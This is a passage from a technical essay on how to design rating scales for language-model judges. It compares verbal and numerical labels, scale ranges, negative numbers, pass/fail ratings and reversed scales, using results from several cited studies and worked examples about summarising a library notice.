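| FLAN PaLM2 XS | 3 | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| FLAN UL2 | 3 | 0.485 | 0.487 |

Words did noticeably better than numbers only for the first model on a three-point scale, where they led on seven of the eight collections. The lead disappeared on a four-point scale. Zhuang and colleagues did not test whether any of these differences were statistically significant.

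Their numerical prompt asked the model to judge relevance on a scale from 0 to 2 without explaining what 1 meant, or even which end of the scale meant relevant. Verbal labels such as "Somewhat Relevant" need no such explanation, so it's perhaps surprising that the numbers did so well. The order also differed, since the verbal prompt listed the most relevant label first and the numerical range started at 0.

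Some of the gaps between words and numbers are also smaller than the effect of changing a single label. Replacing "Not Relevant" with "Irrelevant" on a two-point scale lowered the result from 0.479 to 0.472, a larger difference than the one between words and numbers for FLAN PaLM2 XS or FLAN UL2. Adding definitions of the labels raised the three-point verbal scale from 0.499 to 0.503. Zhuang and colleagues did not try the same definitions with numbers.

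All these results use the probability the model gave to every label, which produces a finely graded score, but most judge prompts use only the label the model writes. When Zhuang and colleagues ranked documents by the written label alone, the three-point verbal scale scored 0.399, the four-point verbal scale scored 0.426, and the five-point numerical scale (0 to 4) scored 0.445. The results rise with the number of points, so they don't establish that numbers are better than words. A scale with more points leaves fewer documents tied, and that alone could account for the order.

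### Evidence from newer models

Few more recent studies have compared verbal and numerical scales. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten current reasoning models on four numerical scales but no verbal one. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) cites both GEMBA and *PrExMe!* but concentrates on how well judges find individual errors in translations. It varies the instructions, the examples and the model.

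*Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares words with numbers on ten-point scales. Models rated aspects of their own answers, such as how well they had understood the task and how confident they were, either from 1 to 10 or with ten expressions such as "to a somewhat large extent" and "to a very large extent". Ratings in the two formats agreed strongly for all the aspects related to competence, and more closely for larger models such as Claude and GPT.

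This suggests that current models can translate between a long verbal scale and a numerical one fairly consistently. But it doesn't show which format is more accurate, because both can be wrong even when they agree. Rating its own understanding is also a different task for a model than judging another model's text.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports essay-marking results for a judge called Jev in two modes, Choice and Score, on six traits such as cohesion and grammar. The share of ratings that exactly matched the reference labels differed by at most 4.6 percentage points between the modes. On five of the six traits, both modes were more than 30 points below human raters, so switching modes did not close the gap.

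Larger changes of format can reverse a verdict. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked three OpenAI models whether one business model was better than another, using a yes/no question, a five-point agreement scale and a probability from 0 to 100. Over 20 runs per format, GPT-4o-mini nearly always answered "No" to the yes/no question but leaned towards "Yes" in the other two formats. The smaller reasoning model o4-mini was more consistent. The number of options changed along with the kind of label, so the experiment cannot show which caused the difference.

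### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

A clean comparison would change the labels and nothing else. For the summary of the library notice, the two prompts could use these scales:

| Numerical label | Verbal label | Description in both prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Excellent | Every statement agrees with the notice |
| 4 | Good | There are small errors, but none that would mislead a reader about what to do |
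| 3 | Fair | One error could mislead a reader about what to do |
| 2 | Poor | Several errors could mislead a reader about what to do |
| 1 | Unacceptable | The summary contradicts the main point of the notice |

The summary should get a 3 or a "Fair", because the wrong reopening date, unlike the window repairs, could mislead a reader. If a judge gives it a 3 in one version and a "Good" in the other, the description cannot be the reason for the difference.

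Both prompts would list the levels in the same order and ask for the rating in the same place in the reply. The researcher would use the same model and texts, treat invalid replies the same way, and convert "Fair" to 3 before calculating any correlation. Each version would need at least two runs to show how many ratings change even when the labels stay the same.

A second pair of prompts, with the same labels but no descriptions, would show whether words help only by making up for missing descriptions. Suppose that without descriptions the correlation with human ratings is 0.50 for numbers and 0.56 for words, and that with descriptions it is 0.60 for both. The advantage of words would then disappear once the prompt describes each level. The three-point results from Zhuang and colleagues would fit this pattern, but they don't establish it, because the numbers never had descriptions.

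Adding explanation to a prompt can make the results worse. When Popov and colleagues tested prompts for finding translation errors with GPT-5.2, a brief prompt reached an F1 of 0.34. Full definitions of the categories and severities lowered it to 0.31, and adding short examples to the definitions raised it to 0.39. A researcher who adds definitions to only one version of a prompt therefore cannot assume that they help it.

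The experiment should include more than one set of adjectives, because the two sets in *PrExMe!* behaved so differently. It should also include several models, because a result for one model may reverse for another.

Such controls are unusual even in studies of numerical scales alone. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) notes that researchers rarely treat the design of a numerical scale as a variable. Li, Dou and colleagues replaced digits with letters and kept the descriptions. Adding a version with adjectives to their experiment would answer much of the question.

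### Advice from vendors and developers

Companies that sell evaluation software often give firmer advice. In a 2024 test of numerical ratings by Arize, one such company, Jolley and a co-author inserted spelling mistakes into a passage and asked GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral to rate the share of misspelled words from 0 to 10, with 3 meaning 30%. GPT-4 gave a 10 to every passage with at least 10% of its words misspelled. Claude's ratings varied widely between runs, and it sometimes gave a score between 1 and 4 when 80% of the words were misspelled. Mixtral, the smallest model, did best.

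Two further tests, on the share of sentences that expressed sadness or frustration, also went badly. GPT-4 gave a 10 whenever more than 30% of the sentences were sad. Jolley concluded that numerical ratings were too unreliable for the models tested and thought that categorical ratings had "a lot of promise".

However, the experiment had no categorical condition, so it cannot show that categories would have worked better. The task was also unlike most judging, because estimating a percentage requires counting, which a model may do badly even if it can tell a good text from a bad one. And a 10 would be a sensible rating of severity for a passage with a mistake in every tenth word, since such a passage is very badly spelled.

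Arize's later test did include categories. Dhinakaran and Chavali (2025) found in *Testing Binary vs Score Evals on the Latest Models* that newer models, including GPT-5-nano, were somewhat more consistent, but that numerical scores still tended to bunch into a few broad bands. Yes/no ratings and letter grades were more stable. Some of that stability comes from having fewer labels. If a judge's score varies between 7 and 8 out of 10 from run to run, a letter grade that covers both stays the same, even though the judge is no more certain.

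Arize's documentation page *Evaluation types* recommends categorical ratings for applications in regular use, but says the categories may be "text labels or distinct numbers". Five integers, each with a description, could therefore count as categorical. The advice is against scales whose points aren't explained to the judge, and it doesn't settle whether to call a point "Fair" or 3.

Langfuse, another maker of evaluation software, added categorical ratings in March 2026. Each example in Pakzad's announcement, *Categorical LLM-as-a-Judge Scores* (2026), has three classes, such as correct, partially correct and incorrect, or resolved, needs follow-up and escalate. Pakzad recommends categories for sorting and routing results because people can interpret and act on them more easily, but still recommends numbers for qualities that vary by degree, such as helpfulness, completeness and faithfulness.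 When Langfuse added true/false ratings a month later, Pakzad repeated that advice for helpfulness in *Boolean LLM-as-a-Judge Scores*.

Arize and Langfuse therefore disagree less than they seem to. Questions such as whether an answer is correct, or whether a support request needs a person's attention, have a few distinct answers that labels describe well. An overall score for fluency has no such natural divisions. Evidence that judges can reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones doesn't show that they can tell Fair from Good, or that they can do so better than they can tell 3 from 4.

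Guidance from model developers adds little on whether to use words or numbers. One example target in OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* is for at least 70% of answers to be "positively rated", which only requires separating positive ratings from negative ones. Twine's *How to Choose Rating Scales for LLM Evaluation* reports that OpenAI recommends pass/fail ratings for reliability, but that advice is about the number of points on the scale and would apply equally to ratings of 0 and 1.

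### Choosing a format for one score

No experiment so far gives a general reason to prefer five adjectives to five integers for a single overall score. Kartáč and colleagues reasonably chose adjectives, but numbers are an equally reasonable choice. The decision can depend on how the ratings will be used. Numbers are convenient if software will average them, whereas a person reading individual verdicts may find "Fair" clearer than a 3. If an application must act on each rating, it may be better to name the action, such as "needs review", than to grade the text.

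Describing each level matters more than choosing its label, because neither a bare number nor a bare adjective conveys the writer's standard. Once all five levels are described, the writer can swap number labels for words, or the reverse, in a few minutes and run both versions of the prompt on some texts that people have already rated. If one version agrees clearly better with the human ratings, it is the better choice for that judge. Otherwise, the more convenient one will do.

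A team should test the result again before applying it to another model, because the models in *PrExMe!* differed so much. Keeping the same format throughout a project is also wise, because if a team switches from numbers to words halfway through, an apparent improvement in its summaries may come from the new labels.

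## Choosing the range of a numerical scale

A prompt that asks for a number must specify which numbers the judge may use. The writer has to decide how many points the scale has, how precise the ratings are, and whether any of the numbers are negative. These choices overlap, since a scale from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 points, as many as a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100.

Experiments from 2026 show that the range of a scale affects a judge's ratings, although some of the effects are only rounding. The range would hardly matter if a judge settled on a verdict and then converted it to the requested range, because rescaling would undo everything except rounding errors.

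### People and models on the same scales

Li and colleagues compared the ranges 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated 150 items on all three scales, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart, which made it harder for them to remember their earlier ratings. The students and the models could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment compares ranges rather than the number of points on a scale.

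For each item, Li and colleagues averaged the students' ratings and the models' ratings, then calculated the ICC between the two averages:

| Benchmark | What the raters judged | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | Moral decisions | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
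| SummEval | Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot replies | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Overall, agreement was highest on the scale from 0 to 5 and lowest on the scale from 0 to 10. The scales ranked the same way on average error, which was 11.1% of the range for 0 to 5, 11.5% for 0 to 100 and 12.2% for 0 to 10. But 0 to 100 did best for sentence similarity, and 0 to 10 did best for chatbot replies. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, fewer than the 30 that Koo and Li recommend, so a few unusual items could reverse a small difference.

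The 0-to-5 scale's lead of 0.013 over the 0-to-100 scale is also small compared with other sources of variation. When Li and colleagues changed how randomly Gemini chose its words, its agreement with people on the 0-to-100 scale went from 0.704 at one setting to 0.784 at the next. An average over six models varies less than one model's results, but a lead this small is still weak evidence that the 0-to-5 scale is better.

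The poor result for 0 to 10 may be due more to the students than to the models. The six models agreed with each other about equally well on all three scales, with ICCs between 0.944 and 0.950. The six female students were about as consistent on 0 to 10 as on 0 to 5, but the ICC for the six male students fell from 0.904 to 0.836. The men's agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751, and the women's only from 0.831 to 0.805. Six men are too few to generalize about men, but their ratings probably explain much of the drop. The result is therefore a weak reason to avoid asking a judge for a rating out of 10.

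The prompt for moral decisions adds some further doubt. As printed, it asks for a rating from 0 to 100 and later inserts whichever range is under test. If the models received it in this form, their instructions conflicted on two of the three scales.

### Finer ratings and rounding

Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten reasoning models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, using four scales and three prompt lengths. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and the models' target was the average of these ratings. The models used whole numbers on every scale except 0 to 1, where the examples in the longer prompts had two decimal places. The table gives the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, and the mean absolute error, both in points on the scale from 1 to 7.

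| Scale | Bias, sentiment | Bias, toxicity | Error, sentiment | Error, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that finer scales do slightly better. Averaged over both tasks, the two finer scales had a bias of 0.08 points and an error of 0.44, against 0.15 and 0.55 for the two coarser ones. However, much of this difference comes from the coarser scale with negative numbers, which runs from −3 to 3. The other coarser scale, from 1 to 7, had a bias of 0.10 and an error of 0.51, only about 0.02 and 0.07 points worse than the finer scales.

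Rounding could explain most of the remaining difference in error. The human score for a sentence is an average, such as 3.4, which a judge limited to whole numbers cannot match. Suppose that a judge's errors would have variance v if it could use any number. Rounding to steps of size s adds a variance of about s²/12. For errors that follow a bell curve, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, which gives

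mean absolute error ≈ 0.8 √(v + s²/12).

On the scale from 1 to 7, the step s is 1. On the scale from 0 to 100, a step is worth only 0.06 points after rescaling, so rounding adds almost nothing. The error for sentiment was about 0.33 on the finer scales. This formula predicts that rounding to whole numbers should raise it to about 0.40, and the actual error on the scale from 1 to 7 was 0.41. For toxicity, the formula predicts an increase from 0.55 to 0.60, and the actual error was 0.61.

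This rough calculation suggests that a finer scale let the judges report their assessments of the sentences more exactly but did not improve the assessments themselves. The added precision is useful if the target is an average of many people's ratings, though a gain of 0.07 points on a range six points wide will rarely change a decision.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Li and colleagues recommend a small range, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff favour finer scales. Their experiments differed in several ways:

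| | Li and colleagues | Vaugrante and Hagendorff |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 0 to 5, 0 to 10, 0 to 100 | 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, 0 to 100 |
| Fractions | On every scale | Only on 0 to 1 |
| Scale that people used | The same as the models | Always 1 to 7 |
| Judges | Six models, with extended reasoning off | Ten reasoning models |
| What they compared with people | The models' average rating | Each judge's own ratings |
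| Main measures | ICC | Bias and mean absolute error |
| Material | Six benchmarks, including summaries and chatbot replies | Short texts, for sentiment and toxicity |

How the two experiments treated fractions explains much of the conflict between their results. A scale from 0 to 5 that allows decimals has a small range but still permits fine distinctions, so Li and colleagues' result does not support using whole numbers. Neither experiment tested whole numbers from 0 to 5 or from 1 to 5. The only range they share is 0 to 100, which did well in both.

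The two experiments are also relevant to different teams. Vaugrante and Hagendorff kept the human scores the same, so any difference between scales came from the judges. Their experiment fits a team that already has human ratings and wants a judge to reproduce them. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the people changed scales along with the models, which is more relevant to a team that is about to collect human ratings and will use the same scale for the judge.

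Finally, the ICC, unlike the mean absolute error, depends on how much the items vary. Averaging six models' ratings also removes much of the rounding error that penalised the coarser scales in the other experiment. For toxicity, the only quality that both experiments covered, Li and colleagues found slightly better agreement on 0 to 5 than on 0 to 100, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff found slightly less error on 0 to 100 than on 1 to 7. Both results can be true, because the differences are small and the experiments used different texts and models.

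### How many points a judge uses

A judge may not use all the points on a long scale. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate news summaries from 1 to 100. The models rarely gave a rating below 60, and they gave round numbers, such as 90 and 95, far more often than numbers like 92. People also tend to favor round numbers.

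GPT-4's average Kendall correlation with expert ratings was 0.34 on a scale from 1 to 5, 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 10 and 0.38 on a scale from 1 to 100. The 10-point scale did better than the 5-point scale probably because it produced fewer ties. When Stureborg and colleagues instead averaged ten ratings of each summary, with more randomness in the model's replies, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38 respectively. Averaging whole numbers produces fractions, so it makes a short scale finer without requiring the judge to distinguish an 87 from an 88.

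GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer work also suggests that adding points to a scale soon stops helping. In tests on chatbot replies, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a five-point scale modestly improved reliability for qualities that vary by degree, such as naturalness and coherence. A seven-point scale gave no consistent further improvement and sometimes reduced reliability.

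Single ratings on short scales can be unreliable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response on scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10. At least 20% of the ratings differed from the judge's most frequent rating for that response. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, which left many good responses tied with bad ones. Going from five points to ten did not fix this, because a judge that avoids the lower half of a 5-point scale can do the same on a 10-point scale.

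*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Doyun Kim, Chanwoo Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how a judge's tendency to give certain numbers can distort the results on an unusual range. GPT-5-mini rated answers to mathematics problems, programming tasks and other requests on scales that included 3.7 to 4.7 and 6.2 to 7.2. On the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, it gave a rating of 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. That rating rescales to only 80 out of 100, even though 7.0 looks like a top mark. On a scale from 0 to 5, the same model gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases.

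Telling a judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer is useful on ordinary scales as well as unusual ones, such as 6.2 to 7.2. Doyun Kim and colleagues tested this instruction by counting how many scores differed from the score on the 0 to 5 scale by more than 10 points out of 100. On the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, the instruction reduced this share from 64.8% to 3.2% for mathematics answers, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% for open-ended requests, perhaps because it is less obvious which of those answers are excellent. Listing all the permitted numbers without saying what earned the top one helped much less.

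Switching between common ranges changed scores less. Going from 0–5 to 0–100 moved 5% of mathematics scores and 24% of instruction-following scores by more than 10 points. The choice of judge mattered even more. Changing the range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

A scale of five to ten whole numbers is a sensible starting point for an overall score, or fewer if the writer cannot say how neighbouring levels differ. A writer can describe five levels in a prompt but not a hundred. If too many texts tie, averaging the scores from a few runs is likely to be more useful than adding levels to the scale.

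### Changing one feature at a time

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, separated the three choices more carefully by comparing pairs of scales that differed in only one feature. Five models rated 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. The 16 scales varied in whether they used whole numbers or decimals, how many whole numbers they covered (3, 5, 11 or 21), and whether they included negative numbers.

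Jo and colleagues rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 and measured how much they changed. They also divided the range into equal thirds, such as "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic", and counted how many texts changed category.

| Feature that changed | Average movement | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or decimals | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Length of the scale | 0.098 | 18.2% |
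| With or without negative numbers | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Rounding also contributes to these figures. After rescaling, a three-point scale of whole numbers offers only 0, 0.5 and 1. A judge that would place a text at 0.30 has to choose 0.5, which moves the text from the lowest third to the middle. The same happens to any text between 0.25 and 0.33, and texts between 0.67 and 0.75 move from the highest third to the middle. If texts were spread evenly over the range, rounding alone would change the category of about 17% of them.

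But rounding does not explain everything. On a 21-point scale, the same calculation predicts that fewer than 2% of texts would change category when the judge switches between whole numbers and decimals, but 18% to 20% did at every length. Jo and colleagues did not subtract the changes that would occur if a model rated the same texts twice on the same scale. Some of the changes must therefore be random variation, and the 20% is best read as an upper limit on the effect of the scale.

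The effect of changing the scale depended heavily on the quality being rated. Changing one feature of the scale moved 8% to 10% of the film reviews into another category, compared with 13% to 15% of the news sentences and 29% to 40% of the comments rated for toxicity.

Rubrics made almost no difference. In this experiment, a rubric divided the quality being rated into parts, such as insults, profanity and threats for toxicity, and the judge rated each part before giving its final score. This can clarify what toxicity includes, but it does not explain how a 2 differs from a 3. The prompts without rubrics already described the low end, middle and high end of the scale, so the result is not evidence against describing each level. More reasoning helped a little, reducing the average movement by 0.006 to 0.016 for the three models Jo and colleagues tested.

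They also compared the ratings with existing human labels. For film reviews, the rank correlation was between 0.87 and 0.90 on three-point scales of whole numbers, and reached 0.95 on some other scales. For political leaning, three points did best, with an average F1 of 0.58 for three whole numbers and 0.48 for 21. A short scale may have matched the human labels for leaning better because they had only three categories (left, centre and right). Those labels also described the news outlet instead of the individual sentence. The number of points should depend partly on how many distinctions the intended use requires.

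### What negative numbers mean

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, the scales from 1 to 7 and from −3 to 3 gave almost identical errors for sentiment. For toxicity, however, the judges over-rated the sentences by 0.31 points on average when they used the scale from −3 to 3. Rounding cannot explain this difference, because the two scales allow equally fine ratings.

A likely reason is that 0 suggests "none". A harmless sentence about the weather should get −3 for toxicity on this scale, but a judge may give it a 0 because it has no toxicity. Rescaling to the range from 1 to 7 turns that 0 into a 4, which the human raters' instructions defined as "Moderately toxic". A judge that made this mistake with one sentence in ten would have an average bias of 0.3 points even if its other ratings were perfect.

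A scale with negative and positive numbers suits sentiment, which runs from negative to positive, with 0 as a natural label for a neutral sentence. Toxicity runs from none to a great deal, so negative numbers have no meaning on a toxicity scale.

Jo and colleagues found a larger effect in online comments. With decimals allowed, the models put 47% to 52% of the comments in the most toxic third of the scale when it included negative numbers, but only 12% to 22% when it didn't, even though the prompt told them to give the lowest score to a comment with no toxicity. The human labels put 43% of the comments in the top third. This is only weak evidence for using negative numbers, because the labels recorded the share of people who called a comment toxic, not how toxic they thought it was, and everyone can agree that a mildly toxic comment is toxic.

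People also read a scale differently when it includes negative numbers. In a survey reported in *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991), 1,032 German adults rated their success in life on an 11-point ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The numbers ran from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to 5 for the others. On the ladder from 0 to 10, 34% chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13% on the ladder from −5 to 5. When both ladders were converted to a 0 to 10 scale, the means were 6.4 and 7.3, respectively.

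Schwarz and colleagues argue that people used the numbers to work out what the words meant. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success next to a 0, but outright failure next to a −5. Someone whose life has had neither great successes nor great failures might therefore choose a low number on the scale that starts at 0, but something near the middle on the scale that starts at −5.

A dislike of giving oneself a negative score is also unlikely to be the main cause. In a second experiment, half of the 101 students rated their own success and childhood happiness, and the other half rated their parents'. The negative numbers raised both sets of ratings by similar amounts. In a further experiment, 22 students read how another person had rated their satisfaction with their own health. The students guessed that the person had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month if the answer was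 −4 on a scale from −5 to 5, but 1.0 times if it was the equivalent 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. They had no reason to protect their own image, yet they read the negative number as worse. A follow-up, *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales*, found the same effect when people rated politicians by post and by telephone.

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may well have picked up the same convention. The two experiments with judges do not prove this, and the only one-sided quality they tested was toxicity. Negative numbers also seem fairly harmless for some ratings. In Doyun Kim and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini's average score for open-ended answers was 97.4 out of 100 on a scale from 0 to 5 and 97.6 on a scale from −5 to 5.

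More detailed instructions can reduce the problem. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompts described every level and gave more examples. With these prompts, 15% of the toxicity judges had a bias above 0.2 points, compared with 45% for the shortest prompts. Removing the −3 to 3 scale lowered the share from 45% to 27% for the shortest prompts, but only from 15% to 10% for the longest, so the detailed prompts had already corrected much of the bias that scale caused.

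The simpler choice is to follow Schwarz and colleagues' advice and match the range of numbers to the quality being rated. Sentiment ratings, which can be negative or positive, can run from −3 to 3. Ratings of toxicity or error severity should start at 0 or 1, with the lowest number defined as none or the least. The overall quality of a summary could be treated as one-sided or two-sided, because a poor summary may lack merits or have serious faults. Using positive numbers with a description for each level avoids having to choose between the two.

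### Pass or fail

The shortest useful scale has two points. hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) argues that engineers should normally start with it. Annotators disagree about whether something deserves a 3 or a 4, and they often pick a middle rating to avoid a hard decision. A pass/fail question forces them to decide and is faster to answer.

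This argument is mainly about people, but it may also apply to judges. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided extreme ratings and favoured the centre of the scale. If judges instead give mostly ratings near the top, they also make fewer distinctions than a five-point scale allows.

Higher agreement alone is a poor reason to choose pass/fail. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, judges decided whether a response satisfied each of a list of criteria. Pairs of these judgments agreed 94.1% of the time. With a third label to separate responses that contradicted a criterion from those that merely failed to satisfy it, agreement was 92.3%. As with Arize's letter grades, having fewer labels raises agreement by itself. After correction for chance, the gap was just as small, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.82, so the third label reduced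 consistency very little.

A judge giving pass/fail ratings also has to decide where the boundary lies, but the ratings don't show where it was drawn. In a separate test by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, judges marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect after being given the right answers. Average accuracy was 96.5%, although the researchers based the correct verdicts partly on the judges' majority verdicts. Wrong answers that the judges passed made up 81% of the mistakes with the shortest prompts and 52% with the longest. The judges were stricter with the longer prompts, but their accuracy was almost the same. Among the 47 most ambiguous answers, two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

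The main drawback of a pass/fail scale is that it discards information. Suppose a pass means at least 4 out of 5, and an old system's summaries are rated 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A new version's summaries are rated 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The average rises from 3.0 to 3.5, but the pass rate stays at one in three, so a team that looked only at passes would miss the improvement.

hamel.dev says that ratings on a scale need larger samples to detect a difference. For ratings of equal quality, the opposite is true. If the ratings follow a bell curve and the pass mark is in the middle, detecting a small difference from pass rates takes about 57% more texts than detecting it from average ratings. Pass/fail can need fewer texts only if it makes the individual verdicts considerably more reliable, and this is something a team can measure with its own judge.

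hamel.dev's answer to the lost information is to ask several pass/fail questions, such as whether each of five expected facts appears. For the summary of the library notice, a judge could check the closing date, the reason for the closure and the reopening date. The summary would pass only the first check. This shows where it went wrong, which a single 3 out of 5 would not. But a simple count would treat "window repairs" and the wrong reopening date as equally bad, and questions about facts do not transfer easily to fluency, where there is no list of items to find.

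Pass/fail works best when the decision has two outcomes. If the library will publish any summary that would not mislead a visitor, the judge can decide just whether a summary would mislead, and this one fails. If the library wants to know whether next month's summaries are better than this month's, a scale from 1 to 5 with each score described will usually be more informative.

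## When a high number means bad

A 5 is usually the best rating on a quality scale but the worst on a scale of error severity. This causes no trouble if a judge takes the meaning of each number from the prompt. But a judge may also tend to treat high numbers as good, which would distort its severity ratings.

Kim and colleagues tested this by reversing which numbers went with which adjectives. Their usual prompts defined 5 as "excellent" and 1 as "very poor". The reversed prompts swapped these meanings but kept the same criteria. Earlier tests of list order, such as the one by Xu and colleagues, moved levels within the list without changing their numbers.

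### Following the word or the number

A reversed rating r needs converting before anyone can compare it with a usual one:

converted rating = (lowest label + highest label) − r.

This is 6 − r on a scale from 1 to 5 and 11 − r on a scale from 1 to 10.

Suppose a judge gives a summary a 4 on the usual scale, one step below excellent. If it follows the wording of the reversed scale, it writes 2, which converts to 6 − 2 = 4, the original rating. If it instead follows the number and writes 4 again, the score converts to 6 − 4 = 2, and the good summary is recorded as poor.

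The test can't detect a misread scale when the judge gives a 3, because a 3 converts to a 3 whichever way the judge reads the scale. A judge that gives only 3s would pass perfectly. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) had four models grade school-leaving essays, and in one setup Mixtral gave every essay a 3.

Kim and colleagues had seven judges, four with downloadable weights and three from OpenAI, rate material from five benchmarks. SummEval contains summaries, and BiGGen Bench contains responses with a separate rubric for each task. MT-Bench contains chatbot replies and is the only one with a ten-point scale. JudgeBench has pairs of answers, exactly one of which is correct, and RewardBench has pairs that differ in helpfulness or safety. The judges rated each member of a pair separately and always wrote their reasoning before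 the score.

### Subtracting ordinary inconsistency

A changed rating does not prove that direction mattered, since judges also change some ratings between two runs of an identical prompt. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the usual prompt a second time and calculated

deficit = repeat agreement − agreement under reversal.

Both terms are shares of ratings that match exactly. These are the results for three of the judges on SummEval (the last column can differ by 0.001 because of rounding):

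| Judge | Repeat agreement | Agreement under reversal | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |

Reversing the scale affected Gemma more than gpt-5.4, although the two changed similar numbers of ratings under reversal. Out of every 1,000 ratings, Gemma changed 192 under reversal and 23 in a plain rerun, while gpt-5.4 changed 181 under reversal and 138 in a plain rerun. Of the seven judges, Gemma had the second-highest agreement under reversal and the second-largest deficit. On MT-Bench, it had the highest agreement under reversal (0.623) and the largest deficit (0.333).

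The subtraction is a rough correction because it takes the usual prompt as the baseline, and the reversed prompt may be more or less repeatable. Kim and colleagues checked this for gpt-4o-mini on part of SummEval. Two runs of the usual prompt agreed on 90.2% of ratings, two runs of the reversed prompt on 86.6%, and one run of each on 65.0%. Using the average of the two repeat figures as the baseline reduced the deficit only from 25.2 to 23.4 percentage points.

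### How much the judges changed

The deficits for all seven judges were as follows:

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
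| gpt-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

Of the 35 deficits, 34 are positive and 30 exceed 0.02, which Kim and colleagues chose as the smallest difference worth attention. Of those 30, 25 also have a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. If direction made no difference, about half of the 35 deficits would be negative by chance.

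The MT-Bench column is not comparable with the others, because exact matches are rarer on a ten-point scale. The judges differ widely within each column, and the larger Qwen model had a bigger deficit than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks. Some of the figures for the OpenAI models are imprecise. For example, the interval around gpt-5-mini's 0.008 on BiGGen Bench extends to 0.100.

Still, the judges mostly followed the words. A judge that ignored them altogether would match its earlier ratings only where it had given a 3. Even gpt-4o-mini, which had the largest deficit on SummEval, reached the same verdict in both directions about 65% of the time. Exact agreement also treats a change from 5 to 4 the same as a change from 5 to 1, so a large deficit may come mostly from small changes.

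Describing every level did not eliminate the problem. The average deficit was 0.08 on BiGGen Bench, whose rubrics describe all five levels, and 0.09 on SummEval, whose prompt describes only the two ends. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so this is a loose comparison. If the reversed list on BiGGen Bench still ran from 1 to 5, the best description also moved from last place to first, so some of the deficit there may be an effect of order.

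Repeating the test with a reversed scale requires changing every line of the prompt that assumes a higher score is better. The usual SummEval prompt includes an instruction to "score 4 or below" if there is even a minor flaw, which has to become "2 or above". The BiGGen Bench prompt likewise labels its reference answer "Score 5". Kim and colleagues state that their prompts were identical apart from the scale, but missing one such line would make a prompt contradict itself, and the resulting errors would look just like those of a judge that habitually follows the numbers.

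### Which verdicts were most fragile

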